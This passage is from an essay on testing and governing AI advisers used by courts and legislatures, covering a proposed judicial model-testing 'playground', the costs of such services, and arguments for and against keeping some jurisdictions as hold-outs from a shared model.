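Ho and Martin want courts to study the models before relying on them. They propose a "playground" that the judiciary would run, where judges could put the same question to several companies' models, inspect the sources and steps behind each answer, and compare the results with ordinary research and known outcomes. Judges would start with public records only. The contracts would bar the companies from training on the courts' material or keeping it, and require them to announce any important change to a model.

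A company can show officials a special version of its product. Ho and Martin recall that Uber identified police regulators and showed them a simulated app full of phantom cars. A court has a better chance of seeing what other users see if it tests a model through its own interface, under a contract that limits such special treatment.

Stanford University runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own model for sentencing, at a cost of more than $7 million.

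Ho and Martin tested a model on questions from a real appeal over TikTok. One question misdescribed an earlier ruling, and the model's answer relied on the false description. Judges who know about this kind of mistake will watch for it. Ho and Martin's main argument against banning AI from chambers is that judges also need experience with this kind of testing to question what lawyers' AI tools have done. They add that a ban may not stop a curious clerk from using a personal device.

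A playground where courts test models works best on questions with known answers. It could show that all the models tend to suggest long detentions, but not whether those suggestions are wrong. It could also make courts more alike, because a judiciary that tests five models together may well end up recommending one. Courts could reduce this risk by writing their test cases separately and exchanging results only afterwards.

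### Harm and unfairness to the hold-outs

Withholding a model's good advice from some decision-makers can hurt the people they serve. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial in which American child-protection teams could see a computer's risk score for some reported families but not for others. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County and found that access to a risk score reduced later reports of maltreatment. A county that gave up such a tool so that others could learn from the comparison would put its own children at greater risk.

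The researchers could get both results only because they withheld the score from some families. In Dane County, the same kind of trial found no benefit. Withholding the score temporarily is therefore justified while nobody knows whether the advice helps, but less so once the answer is clear.

One reason to keep some hold-outs permanently comes from medicine. Suppose a program predicts heart attacks, and doctors give drugs to the patients it rates as high-risk. Fewer of those patients then have heart attacks, and if the developers retrain the program on the new records, it will underestimate the risk such patients face without the drugs. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue that developers need some patients whose doctors receive no score, so that the records still show the risk under ordinary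 care. They also say that hold-outs may be unjustifiable where patients could come to serious harm, even if the patients volunteer. Applied to governments, that limit would rule out hold-outs on many of the questions where a moral error would do the most damage.

The second objection is that unequal treatment is unfair in itself, whatever the average result. In the example above, people in a hold-out state are four times as likely to live under the wrong rule. Chislett and colleagues call the medical version a postcode lottery. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a "checkerboard" law, such as one making abortion a crime only for women born in even years, would rest on principles that contradict each other. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that a single principle, the need to find out what works, justifies how an experiment treats both groups, and that a random draw gives everyone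 the same chance of either treatment. In 1973 an American appeal court accepted a state's welfare experiment, and Judge Henry Friendly wrote that equal protection does not force a state to choose between doing nothing and acting statewide.

Their reply works better for a two-year trial than for a permanent arrangement. It is also easier to accept if the hold-outs choose the role, since voters in one state may decide to do without the adviser. But volunteers are less representative, and they give up the adviser's help mostly for the benefit of others, so the other states could reasonably compensate them.

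### Correcting one model instead of fifty laws

A developer can correct a shared model once for everyone, while fifty legislatures must each change their own law. After Nebraska ended the marital exemption from rape law, it took 17 years for every other state to do so even in part. Once corrected, a shared model could give every legislature new advice the next day. On this view, hold-outs preserve a slow way of finding mistakes when a much faster way of fixing them is available.

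But a developer can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that unless some patients are treated without a medical risk score, later updates to the score would be worse for the whole population. Similarly, if courts followed a model and its developer trained the next version on their rulings, the rulings would seem to confirm the model's judgment. Even technical faults can go unnoticed. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania discovered only some time after launch that its child-protection software had been miscalculating some families' risk scores. A developer that can change every jurisdiction's advice overnight can also spread a new mistake just as quickly, and it alone decides what counts as a correction.

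However, people can discover many errors without hold-outs, through accident figures or complaints, and a company that receives complaints from all fifty states may spot a pattern that no single state could see. Developers can also search for errors by hiring critics who disagree with the model or comparing its judgments with the public's. Hold-outs don't always notice errors, either. At least 32 American states passed sterilization laws without any AI to advise them, and three hold-outs chosen at random in 1930 might well have agreed with the rest.

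People have also recognised moral errors before any comparison was possible. When Governor Pennypacker vetoed Pennsylvania's sterilization bill in 1905, no state had yet passed such a law. His own conviction, which the bill's supporters did not share, was enough. A developer could hire people with convictions like his, but it would have to listen to them even when its other advisers, and perhaps its own model, thought they were wrong.
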